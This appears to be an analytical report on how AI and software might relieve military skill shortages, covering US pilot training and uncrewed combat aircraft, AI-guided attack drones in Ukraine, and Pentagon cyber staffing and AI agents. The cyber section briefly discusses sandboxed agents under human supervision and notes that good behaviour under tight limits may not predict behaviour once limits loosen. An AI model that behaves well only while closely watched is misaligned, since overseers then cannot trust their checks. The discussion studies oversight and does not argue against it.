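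AI could probably help with many of these tasks too. Many people at Bletchley worked on translation, sorting and indexing, which are all work with data. Software that could decode and type would have cleared the Middle East backlog of 1941, but even software as inventive as Turing would have needed to type to clear it. However, neither the HAWK work nor the December statements tested a whole intelligence service, and agencies seldom reveal how well their systems work.

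A service also has to keep its success secret. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme within days of the published attack, and a government that learned of a weakness in its own cipher would try to replace it. Bletchley could keep reading German messages partly because the Germans still trusted Enigma. A state that finds a weakness today therefore has good reason to hide it, and rivals who suspect it has done so may become more afraid of war. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government and then the public what they had found, which made the discoveries more useful to defenders and less useful to anyone who hoped to read other people's messages for years.

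## The US Air Force pilot shortage and aircraft that fly themselves

In September 2026 the US Air Force was short of 2,407 pilots, though it was about to reach its long-standing goal of training 1,500 in a year. The gap is less than two years' output, but Lieutenant General Clark Quinn, who runs the service's training, expects it to take 15 to 20 years to close. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force*, explains that many of the empty posts are staff jobs for pilots well into their careers.

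Software can now fly a fighter in a mock dogfight against a human pilot, but so far it has copied the handling of an aircraft much better than the work of the experienced people the Air Force is short of.

### The size of the shortage

The shortage was slightly larger in April, when General John Lamontagne, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, put it at 2,470 in testimony to Congress (Lamontagne, 2026, *Current Readiness of the Joint Force*). The service expected to fill 88.5% of its flying posts in 2026, down from 91.9% in 2025, according to budget documents covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sabbaticals for Pilots?*. If the 88.5% and the 2,470 refer to the same set of posts, the Air Force needs about 21,000 pilots and has about 19,000.

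The Air Force has been short of fighter pilots since at least 2006, when it lacked 200. By 2017 it expected to be short of 1,055 out of an authorised 3,781, according to *U.S. Air Force Pilot Shortage* (Hoadley, 2017). Air & Space Forces Magazine more recently reported a shortage of 1,150. The Air Force expects to fill less than 70% of its fighter and bomber posts in 2027.

Training a combat pilot takes about five years. After more than a year of basic instruction, a pilot needs another 250 flying hours and 60 simulator sessions to qualify as an F-35 flight leader, who directs a small group of aircraft. RAND estimated in 2019 that the cost of training a fighter pilot ranged from $5.6 million for the F-16 to $10.9 million for the F-22. MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, puts the cost at roughly $11 million but gives no source.

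The number of pilots also depends on how long they stay. If output and departures are steady:

pilots in the force = new pilots a year × average years of service

With 1,500 new pilots a year, the Air Force could sustain a force of 21,000 only if they stayed an average of 14 years. Keeping them one more year would eventually add 1,500 pilots, all of them experienced.

The Air Force offers bonuses of up to $50,000 a year, or $600,000 over 12 years, to pilots who agree to stay. It had expected to pay 10,000 bonuses in 2026 but now expects to pay 6,333. Matt Donovan, a former F-15 pilot who once led the service as a civilian, says money won't be enough because "flyers want to fly". He understands that they now get about half as many flights as they did 10 or 15 years ago. Lamontagne also blames unpredictable schedules and office duties.

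### Why more students do not quickly help

New pilots need experienced ones to fly with. Suppose a squadron has 30 pilots and can make 260 training flights a month, each lasting an hour and a half. Whenever a new pilot flies, an experienced one has to lead from a second aircraft. The table compares this squadron when a third of its pilots are new and when two-thirds are.

| | 20 experienced, 10 new | 10 experienced, 20 new |
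|---|---|---|
| Monthly flights for each new pilot | 10 | 6.5 |
| Monthly flights for each experienced pilot | 8 | 13 |
| Flights each experienced pilot spends leading new ones | 5 | 13 |
| Months for a new pilot to fly 250 hours | 17 | 26 |
| New pilots who reach 250 hours each year | 7 | 9 |

Doubling the number of new pilots raises the yearly output of experienced ones only from seven to nine. It also leaves the experienced pilots no flights for their own advanced training, and the squadron would be weaker in combat. RAND researchers describe a related problem, the "aging rate deficit", in which new pilots come to dominate a squadron, which then needs more flying hours to make them experienced. The squadron could solve this by flying more, but only if it had enough aircraft, spare parts and mechanics.

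American fighter squadrons seem to be flying much less than the squadrons in this example. John Venable, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that studies air power, says fighter pilots are flying once a month but need about nine flights a month to count as ready for combat (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum to be deemed combat*). At that rate, a pilot would take nearly 14 years to fly 250 hours.

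One flight a month may not be typical. The Air Force wants 229,000 flying hours for combat aircraft in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Requests 1.1M Flying Hours in 2027*. Even if fighter pilots got all of those hours, including the bombers' share, each would fly only about three to five times a month, assuming there are roughly as many fighter posts as in 2017. General Ken Wilsbach, the chief of staff, wants fighter pilots to fly three times a week. Lamontagne told Congress that Wilsbach also wants mechanics to have the parts this would require.

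### Is training too long?

The Air Force reached 1,500 graduates partly by using the aircraft and instructors of civilian flying schools. Since 2025, students have trained at these schools first, so they start military training with about 120 flying hours instead of 30. Walsh (2026), in *Air Force On Track To Graduate 1,500 Pilots Under New Training Model*, reports that the service has also cut the days students spend on the T-6, its basic military trainer, by 31%.

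Tony Carr, who served in the Air Force, argues in *The Need for Speed* (Carr, 2026) that the new system lowers standards to produce more pilots. He objects especially to using simulators in place of flying. This criticism is plausible, but he offers no results from the new course. The Luftwaffe cut its students' total flying time, whereas these students may well fly more, though much of it in light civilian aircraft. Their performance in fighters will be better evidence of whether standards have fallen than the number of training days.

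Others think military courses contain too much. Major General Craig Wills, who then ran the Air Force's flying training, criticised a system that put everyone through the same 52 weeks, even people who could already fly. He wanted students to advance once they were competent, according to The War Zone's *The Truth About The Air Force's Biggest Changes To Pilot Training*.

In *Air Samurai*, Mills and Phillips-Levine (2023), two American officers, make a stronger version of this argument about the Navy. They compare it to wartime Japan, which they say had superb pilots but too few of them. They argue that the Navy wastes time teaching students to do what its aircraft now do automatically. Students had to make at least 250 practice landings at an airfield before landing on a carrier. The carrier course took more than 17 flying hours, and moving the jets to the coast for each session took nearly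 120 flights.

The Navy's current fighters have software called Precision Landing Mode, which makes most of the small corrections a pilot once had to make while approaching a carrier. On a 2022 deployment, an officer saw many new pilots land just as well as colleagues with hundreds of carrier landings. The Navy then tried sending only half of its trainee fighter pilots to a carrier during basic jet training. The others made their first carrier landing later, in the type of aircraft they would fly in service. Early results showed little difference between the two groups' landing grades.

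This is good evidence for dropping one exercise, but the comparison with Japan doesn't support shorter courses in general, because Japan's shortened courses contributed to its heavy losses. The Navy can safely drop a skill if software reliably does the same job. In response to the worry that the software might fail, the two officers point out that these jets cannot fly without their computers, so even a pilot who could land by hand would have to eject.

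### Empty desks or empty cockpits

The Air Force has protected its front-line squadrons from the shortage by leaving staff jobs empty. Around 2021, when it was short 1,650 pilots, it was putting more senior officers into flying posts and recalling retired pilots, according to Flying's *U.S. Air Force is Short 1,650 Pilots, Report Says*. An official said the Air Force kept its operational units fully manned.

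The Mitchell Institute (2025) argues that the shortage harms combat power, and notes that since the Cold War the Air Force has closed more than half of its pilot training bases and retired more than half of its combat aircraft. The institute belongs to an association that campaigns for a stronger Air Force, so it has some reason to emphasise the danger. But the squadron example fits its argument that a shortage of fighter pilots leaves fewer instructors at the front, which slows everyone else's training.

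Lamontagne told Congress that recent operations had demonstrated the service's readiness. Those operations are limited evidence about a long war, because an air force can fill its best squadrons for a short campaign by taking people from other posts. It would then have few experienced pilots left to replace losses or plan the next campaign. Staff officers also help choose new aircraft and write tactics, so the harm from leaving their posts empty may take years to appear.

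Aircraft are probably a tighter limit than pilots at present. American law requires the Air Force to have at least 1,145 fighters assigned to units for wartime missions (Congressional Research Service, *Air Force Fighter Force Structure*). The fleet fell below that number in 2026 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *As Fighter Fleet Shrinks Below Legal Minimum, Pfluger Sounds Alarm*). If fighter pilots can't get enough flights, another pilot would not add many flights. In a long war, aircraft and pilots would both be hard to replace, because a new F-35 arrives two to three years after the government pays for it and a new combat pilot takes five years.

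### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, held a contest between AI programs that flew simulated F-16s. Eight teams entered. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds. The program had learned by trial and error in simulation.

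The contest left out much of a fighter pilot's job. Each side faced one opponent and could use only a gun, although missiles decide most modern air combat. The software received the exact positions of both aircraft, which a real pilot has to work out from sensors and eyesight. It also fired in head-on passes so close that safety rules forbid them in training. The human pilot wore a virtual reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move.

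DARPA and the Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 with computers that allow other software to fly it. AI first flew it in December 2022. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights.

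The flights show that the software could control a real fighter in close combat while obeying safety rules, which the 2020 contest had not tested. DARPA did not publish who won, so there is no evidence from the flights that the software was better than a human. The Swedish manufacturer Saab tested fighting at longer range in 2025, when software from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen fighter against simulated opponents and then a real one. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot on board when to fire.

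### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force plans to use such software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes aircraft that could carry out a mission without step-by-step instructions. In 2024 the service asked for $8.9 billion over five years and chose two companies, General Atomics and Anduril, to build test aircraft.

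General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Anduril said that nobody had flown its aircraft by stick and throttle from the ground, even on the first flight. By February 2026 the Air Force had installed mission software from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the 2020 contest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Netherlands has agreed to pay for two of the first CCAs, although they are still in development.

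The Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft and owns the standard that connects them, so it can replace one company's program with another's. Moving a program to a different type of aircraft still takes work. Shield AI needed 180 days to fit its software to a Kratos target drone, but could then copy it to every drone of that type.

In 2023 Air Force leaders used 1,000 CCAs as a planning figure, two for each of 500 advanced fighters. They hoped each would cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35. The Air Force planned to have only 100 to 150 of the first version by the end of the decade, though CSIS describes an eventual goal of thousands.

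With two CCAs for each fighter, each pilot would fly one aircraft and direct two more. In principle, the Air Force could therefore add 1,000 CCAs without adding pilots, though it would still need people to launch, arm and repair them. The right number of CCAs for each pilot is uncertain, because directing them takes attention, and a pilot under attack has little to spare. The Air Force has set up an experimental unit to work out such questions.

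CCAs should also need far fewer training flights. When the Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the likely home of its first CCA unit, it said the aircraft would not need many daily flights to stay ready. Human pilots need about nine flights a month to maintain their skills, but software does not degrade without practice. Crewed fighters could keep most of the fuel and mechanics' time, although their pilots would have to practise working with the CCAs.

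### Which parts of the job software can do

Software has so far taken over the parts of a pilot's job that are easiest to define and test.

| Part of the job | What software has done |
|---|---|
| Landing on a carrier | Makes most of the corrections on the Navy's current fighters |
| Avoiding the ground | Takes control of an F-16 that is about to crash, which had saved at least nine lives by 2023 |
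| Close combat with one opponent | Flew mock dogfights in the X-62A with safety pilots on board |
| Carrying out an assigned mission | Under test in CCAs, with people giving the orders |
| Leading many aircraft, or judging unclear targets | Not tested in the DARPA contest or the X-62A dogfights |
| Teaching new pilots and planning campaigns | Outside the scope of these programmes |

Uncrewed aircraft can also fire missiles. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile while working with two crewed aircraft. But hitting a target drone on a test range is much easier than deciding whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile while an enemy jams radios and radar.

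The Air Force is shortest of the skills in the last two rows, which its pilots learn partly by starting in a simpler job. A new fighter pilot flies as a wingman, following a more experienced leader, and later becomes a leader and then an instructor. CCAs are meant to do much of a wingman's work. If they filled most wingman positions, an air force would need fewer new pilots but would have to find another way to train its flight leaders.

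## Ukraine's drone operators and guidance software

The US Air Force is still testing software to fly combat jets, but Ukraine and Russia already use much simpler software in battle. It steers a cheap attack drone through the last few hundred metres to its target, where operators often lose the radio link. People need weeks or months of practice to fly this stretch well by hand, while a module that does it costs $50 to $100. The software has clearly made drones more accurate, but much of the gain probably comes from overcoming jamming rather than replacing skill.

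### What an operator has to learn

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft with four propellers and an explosive charge. Its operator wears goggles that show the view from its camera and usually flies it straight into the target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he explains that these drones are agile but unstable, and cannot really hover or fly slowly, because their design comes from hobby racing.

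The operator controls the drone's tilt, turn and power by hand. The drones Jajcay described had no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator had to tell the operator where to fly. Hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends, so the operator often loses the video just before the drone hits. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). The delay matters most against moving vehicles. An operator who chases a truck from behind has some time to react, but one who meets it head-on has to predict where it will go.

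Ukrainian soldiers who train NATO troops say a competent drone pilot needs at least 30 hours on a simulator and 30 hours of real flying (Baker 2026, *Ukraine Teaches NATO It Takes 60 Hours To Train Competent Drone Pilot*). Ukraine's basic course took about five weeks when Jajcay served. He doubted the quality of its graduates and thought real proficiency took months. Most of the pilots he met had skipped the course and learned on the job. By spring 2026 most new pilots went to a flight school first, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Training a drone pilot still takes far less time than the five years the US Air Force needs to train a combat pilot.

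### Skill and jamming

Skill makes a large difference to hit rates. Front-line operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50%. An interview quoted in *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* gives higher figures, 40 to 50% for average pilots and 70 to 80% for the best. The gap is large enough that the two sources may be using different definitions of a mission or a success.

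Jajcay kept his own count, which also shows why missions failed.

| Result | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else, including pilot error | up to about 10% |

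The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows. If the categories do not overlap, perfect flying would have raised the team's hit rate by at most 10 percentage points, while a drone that needed no radio link could have raised it by up to 37. In practice the categories overlap somewhat, because a good pilot can sometimes hit a target despite a failing signal by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it in. The team's work was also fairly easy, since another weapon had already hit most of its targets.

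Trained crews often could not fly. A quarter of the drones had faults that stopped them from taking off. Crews waited up to half an hour for a free radio frequency, and Ukrainian jamming sometimes grounded them for hours. By the bottleneck test, this team lacked working drones and usable radio links more than it lacked pilots, but it was only one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting.

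Russian forces also reduce the supply of good operators by trying to find and attack them. When an experienced operator dies, the replacement may be able to fly after five weeks but will take months to become as good. Reliable figures for these losses are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the losses limit Ukraine more than its general shortage of soldiers does.

### How the software guides a drone

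The operator still flies most of the mission. With VGI-9, a widely used guidance system that CSIS describes, the operator flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly the enemy is jamming the signal. If the link starts to fail, the operator can switch on cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

The operator then finds a target in the camera feed and locks on to it. In a similar system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, flipping a switch puts a red square around the target. One program follows the target from one image to the next, another steers the drone towards it, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. The operator can let go of the controls, and the drone keeps flying towards the target even if the radio link fails.

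The Fourth Law's module can guide a drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. It works well against the portable jammers that Russian troops place around valuable equipment. These jammers reach about 200 to 300 metres, so the operator can lock on to a target before the drone enters the jammed area. The module helps much less if a stronger jammer cuts the link before the operator has seen a target.

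A drone fitted with the module cost about $448 in September 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). The Fourth Law said its module raised the cost of a drone by about 10% and made strikes two to four times as effective. If that is right, each hit costs between about a quarter and just over half as much as before.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases, or about a million drones, to have such guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ukraine probably fell well short. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported in November that Ukraine had dozens of such systems, but that only some of them were in thousands of drones. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's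 Ministry of Defence (2026) counted more than 70 AI systems in use and set a goal of putting AI on every front-line drone.

### How much it improves hit rates

CSIS estimated in March 2025 that guidance software raises drone hit rates from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, a crew would use five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

The estimate comes from interviews rather than trials. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but some of those companies sell the software. The estimate would also be too high if the interviewees counted only drones that got close enough to lock on. A hit can mean striking any part of a tank, which may not destroy it. Kirichenko (2025) gives a rise from a higher starting rate, 30 to 50%, to around 80%, which is closer to a doubling.

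CSIS's figures, if right, suggest that the software does more than copy a good pilot. In the same report, a highly skilled operator without the software hits 30 to 50% of the time. The software does considerably better, probably in large part because it does not need the radio link. It may help beginners most, since they gain both the skill and the protection from jamming.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, provides better evidence. In September 2026, seven companies tested their systems under the same rules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

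Three attempts each is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If every system had hit only half the time, each company would have had an even chance of passing, and six or more would have passed about one time in 16. But the ministry did not mention any jamming in the test, and soldiers at the front also have to find the vehicle. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since January, but without the number of attempts, the increase shows only that the software is used much more widely.

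In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". It struggled to follow moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Most of the systems in the 2026 test could do both, at least on a range and with fairly large drones.

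More advanced drones have had trouble at the front. Helsing, the German company whose software flew a Gripen fighter in 2025, also supplies Ukraine with the HX-2, a winged attack drone that can find possible targets itself. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a mission near Pokrovsk on which the motor failed to start at first. The crew then launched the drone but had to give up because clouds made navigation difficult. On their next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. Helsing disputed German newspaper reports of crashes and a low hit rate in earlier tests, and says too few HX-2s have flown at the front to judge them. Its older, simpler HF-1 also did badly at first, but after Helsing made changes it hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk, according to a sergeant in the unit.

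### Russia's guided drones

Russia began using target-tracking software on its Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023. The software was unreliable. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that flies itself to a target an operator has chosen.

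Russia has also tried to make drones that choose targets without an operator. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone that could reportedly select and attack targets without a person's approval and reportedly flew in test groups of two to six. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in the spring of 2025. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, reports that Russian drones and missiles now lock on to targets automatically and continue after losing contact. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of new Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. These accounts come from Russia's enemy and give no hit rates, so they show that Russia has the technology but not how well it works.

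### Cable instead of software

Both armies also use an older method to counter jamming: they control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, while its tracking software was still unreliable, and Ukraine then hurried to catch up. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about 20%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

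A cable protects the link from jamming but doesn't reduce the need for pilots. It may increase that need, because the operator must avoid snagging the cable, and Jajcay heard that these drones were harder to fly than radio-controlled ones. An army limited mainly by a shortage of pilots would have gained little from switching to them, so their spread suggests that jamming limited both armies more than a shortage of pilots did, at least in 2024 and 2025.

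Ukraine has more reason than Russia to save skilled labour because it has fewer people. Its commanders want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat wherever possible. Russia can recruit operators more easily, but it still has to train them, and there is much less evidence about how well it does so.

### The skills a guided drone still needs

A Ukrainian instructor told CSIS that a soldier can learn to use the automatic mode in 30 minutes to a day. The mode removes much of the practice an operator once needed for the final approach, but the operator still has to fly the drone to the right area and recognise a target. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that fast interceptor drones, which chase other aircraft, still depended on skilled pilots in October 2025. In the same article, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, says that mass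 use of fully autonomous drones was "nowhere in sight".

Finding targets is becoming easier to automate too. Ukraine's military software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in its drone video and takes about two seconds for each item. People still have to find the other 30% and decide what to attack. The HX-2 drone cannot detect whether its target is already destroyed. Long-range attacks need far more preparation. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, written by analysts he never meets.

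Drones with guidance software still need people to repair them, and the software can add to the work. Fitting one company's module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. The HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk included a pilot, a navigator, a technician and an electrician, and the technician and electrician got the drone into the air after its motor failed. A Ukrainian drone school now teaches drone engineering as well as flying, and its students learn to solder and find faults, according to The Washington Times (2026). Crews also need to understand electronic warfare well enough to choose a route and a frequency, and to lock on to a target before the signal fails.

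The scarcest new skill may be updating the software. Both armies use decoys and camouflage, so developers have to keep retraining the software on new images. Ukraine has given companies access to 5 million labelled battlefield images, but in 2025 it was reportedly short of AI specialists and computing power. These specialists take longer to train than drone pilots, but Ukraine needs far fewer of them because one improvement can go into thousands of drones.

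Russia can also learn from the drones it captures. If a drone carries guidance software, Russia may get expertise that would otherwise have stayed with a pilot several kilometres behind the front. Either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, and VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission.

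## Cyber forces and AI agents

People who attack and defend computer networks work entirely with data, so software may be able to do more of their job than of a pilot's or a drone operator's. The US military says it has too few people who do this work well. In 2026 it was training AI agents to fill some of the same posts. These systems use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. The best agents can already do much of the work of breaking into a simulated network. But a shortage of operators may not be the main limit on American cyber operations.

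### The Cyber Mission Force

US Cyber Command runs the American military's operations in computer networks, and its main units are the teams of the Cyber Mission Force. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each supply some of the people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), some teams block foreign attacks on the country, some carry out operations for commanders in other parts of the military, Cyber Protection Teams defend the military's own networks, and support teams supply analysis and planning. The force reached its full size of 133 teams and about 6,200 people in 2018, and in 2022 it got permission to add up to 14 more teams.

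The Defense Department has no complete list of its cyber staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had to ask 134 organisations for their numbers and then found 360 more. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) counts 5,113 military and civilian staff in the Cyber Mission Force, or about 38 for each of the 133 teams. That is about 1,100 fewer than in 2018, but the two totals may count different things, so the difference is not a reliable measure of vacancies. Staffing levels vary widely. One organisation under Cyber Command had filled 46 of its 113 posts, while another had 144 people for 86 posts.

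News reports sometimes cite a much larger shortage. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official who works on cyber staffing, said the department was short of 24,000 people out of about 240,000. Those figures cover the whole cyber workforce, including ordinary IT staff, so they are a poor guide to staffing on the mission teams.

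### Training and keeping operators

The post of interactive on-net operator, which involves working directly on a target's network, is one of the hardest to fill. Training an operator takes from one to nearly three years and costs between $220,000 and $500,000, according to GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022). At the time of that audit, the Navy and the Air Force required operators to serve another three years after training. The Marine Corps did not, and a marine who began the course as early as possible would have about 13 months left to serve after finishing it. If the training costs $360,000, the middle of the range, the Marine Corps would pay about $330,000 for each year of work from a marine who left after 13 months, compared with $120,000 for one who stayed three years. Army officials told the auditors that some officers had finished a year-long course and left soon afterwards.

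The same audit shows that high overall staffing can hide shortages in particular jobs. In 2021 the Army had filled 98% of its posts for enlisted cyber specialists. These specialists did eight different jobs for Cyber Command, and three of those jobs were critically short of staff. The command considered all three especially valuable. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps did not track staffing by job in their main personnel systems, so their personnel chiefs could not easily see the problem.

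Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute that helped run a commission on how to build a separate cyber service. In FDD's *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), he says he had claimed for years that the military had too few cyber staff. Someone from the National Security Agency then told him that the total was closer to what the military needed than he had implied, and that the real shortage was of "masters", the most skilled of three grades. The US Air Force has a similar problem, because it can find student pilots more easily than flight leaders.

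Some masters leave for private companies, and the National Security Agency recruits others. Montgomery says that pay matters to people who leave, but that their main complaint is how the government organises cyber work. They also resent working beside someone from another service who earns more with the same or fewer qualifications.

Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, describes the Pentagon's attempt in 2026 to fix the pay problem by rewarding higher skill in five jobs. The scheme would also have ended older bonuses on 1 October, cutting some people's pay by between $100 and $1,000 a month. The Pentagon then agreed to pay people in those jobs the higher of the old and new amounts for another year. It says that more than 21% of the Cyber Mission Force has earned higher qualifications since it announced the scheme in June.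 Four months is a short time to become much better at this work, so many of these people probably had the skills already and now had a reason to prove them.

Many of these problems come from how the military is organised. Each service recruits mainly for its own kind of warfare, and Montgomery complains that recruiters test push-ups and running but not programming. In 2017 Congress gave the head of Cyber Command authority over cyber bonuses and assignments, but only in coordination with the service chiefs. Joshua Stiefel, the commission's co-chair, says no commander has been able to use it. The Pentagon itself said in November 2025 that its traditional ways of building forces had not met the needs of cyber operations (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon revising cyber mission force generation*).

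The commission wants planning done for a separate service with about 20,000 active-duty members. Its job was to design such a service, not decide whether the country needs one, and Montgomery had already argued for one. Some former Cyber Command officials reply that the current force already adapts well and reorganising it would disrupt operations at a bad time.

### Unfilled posts and lost operations

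An empty post means that a service has not met its staffing plan. The service has lost military power only if filling the post would have made an operation possible or stopped an attack. The plan may also be wrong. Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert, asks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain* whether the Pentagon needs people in uniform for cyber work and, if so, how many.

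There is some direct evidence that staff shortages weaken cyber defense. MeriTalk reports that auditors found the Air Force had left some high-risk weaknesses unrepaired at sites the military considers critical, and that they blamed staff shortages and poor communication. With more staff, the Air Force would probably have repaired some of these weaknesses.

The evidence is weaker for attack. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said of cyber operations that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have". Her remark suggests that commanders want operations they cannot get. But commanders can request operations with very little effort, and Sutton was arguing for a larger set of cyber capabilities. She also did not say whether the shortage was of operators, ways into enemy networks, intelligence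 or something else, whereas the codebreakers who wrote to Churchill in 1941 listed the typists and clerks they lacked.

Legal authority was probably a tighter limit before 2018, when the military gained authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity. The Cyber Mission Force reached full size that year, so some of its trained teams may have been waiting for permission to act. Authority seems less likely to be the main limit now, although senior officials must still approve sensitive operations.

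A lack of intelligence may limit cyber operations. An operator has to know which network matters, what runs on it and what would happen if it failed, and also needs a way in. Stiefel says that commanders have repeatedly asked over the years for a centre to supply basic intelligence for cyber operations, and that the Pentagon's current reform does not provide one. CSIS, the commission's other host, also lists fragmented authorities alongside shortages of talent. None of these sources gives the number of operations that failed or never began for lack of intelligence, so the size of this problem is unknown.

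The effect of cyber operations can be hard to judge, even in a famous case. During the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the power went out, and President Trump and others credited a cyberattack. Experts told CyberScoop that cyber operations may have played a part but that the physical attacks could have caused the blackout on their own. Without knowing whether cyber operators caused the blackout, outsiders can hardly estimate what additional operators would have achieved.

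Montgomery has every reason to stress the shortage, but he says that Cyber Command is "doing okay", though he expects it to fall behind. Most likely, defence needs more people of several kinds, while attack needs more masters and better intelligence. A thousand new graduates would add little to attack until some of them became masters.

### Agents in Army posts

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for its network teams. The task force, with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, began with agents for a few jobs, including data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

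Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the task force trains the agents and has them practise in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. People check the agents' work, retrain them, and over time let them work in the Army's part of the military network. Eubank said the Army treats each agent like a basic-level human operator and gives it more freedom as it improves. He said none had "strayed to this point".

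That is a sensible way to start, but it is not yet evidence that agents can replace a team. The Army has published no figures on how many intrusions the agents find and miss, or how often they raise false alarms. Good behaviour under tight limits is also weak evidence of how the agents will behave when the Army loosens those limits.

The number of agents a command can use depends heavily on how much checking each one needs. Eubank described people and agents working in pairs. If every agent needs its own experienced partner, a command with 40 such people can use only 40 agents, however many copies it could run. If each person could safely supervise five, the command could use 200. When supervision is the limit, the Army would gain far more from improving it than from copying another agent. The people best able to supervise are probably the masters the Army is already short of.

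Cyber Command also raised its budget request for AI in cyber operations from $5 million for 2026 to $138 million for 2027, according to budget documents cited in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). According to the documents, operators need AI to handle large amounts of data and respond to threats faster than people could alone. At GAO's figures for training costs, $138 million would train between about 280 and 630 on-net operators, but none would be ready for at least a year.

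The request is only about 3% of the $4.1 billion sought for Cyber Command in the 2027 budget. Poor coordination may be a bigger problem than money. The command has had a chief AI officer since 2025, but its AI projects are scattered, and Matishak reports that current and former officials were unsure where the work was centred. One official said that everyone was doing their own "home brew" project. Separate projects could easily produce many agents that do the same simple job.

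Other parts of the Pentagon are changing the work rather than the number of staff. All of the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff will have to train in AI, and Gorak wants to hire people by testing them on the job's tasks. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, wants more technology and better use of the skilled people the department already has (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*).

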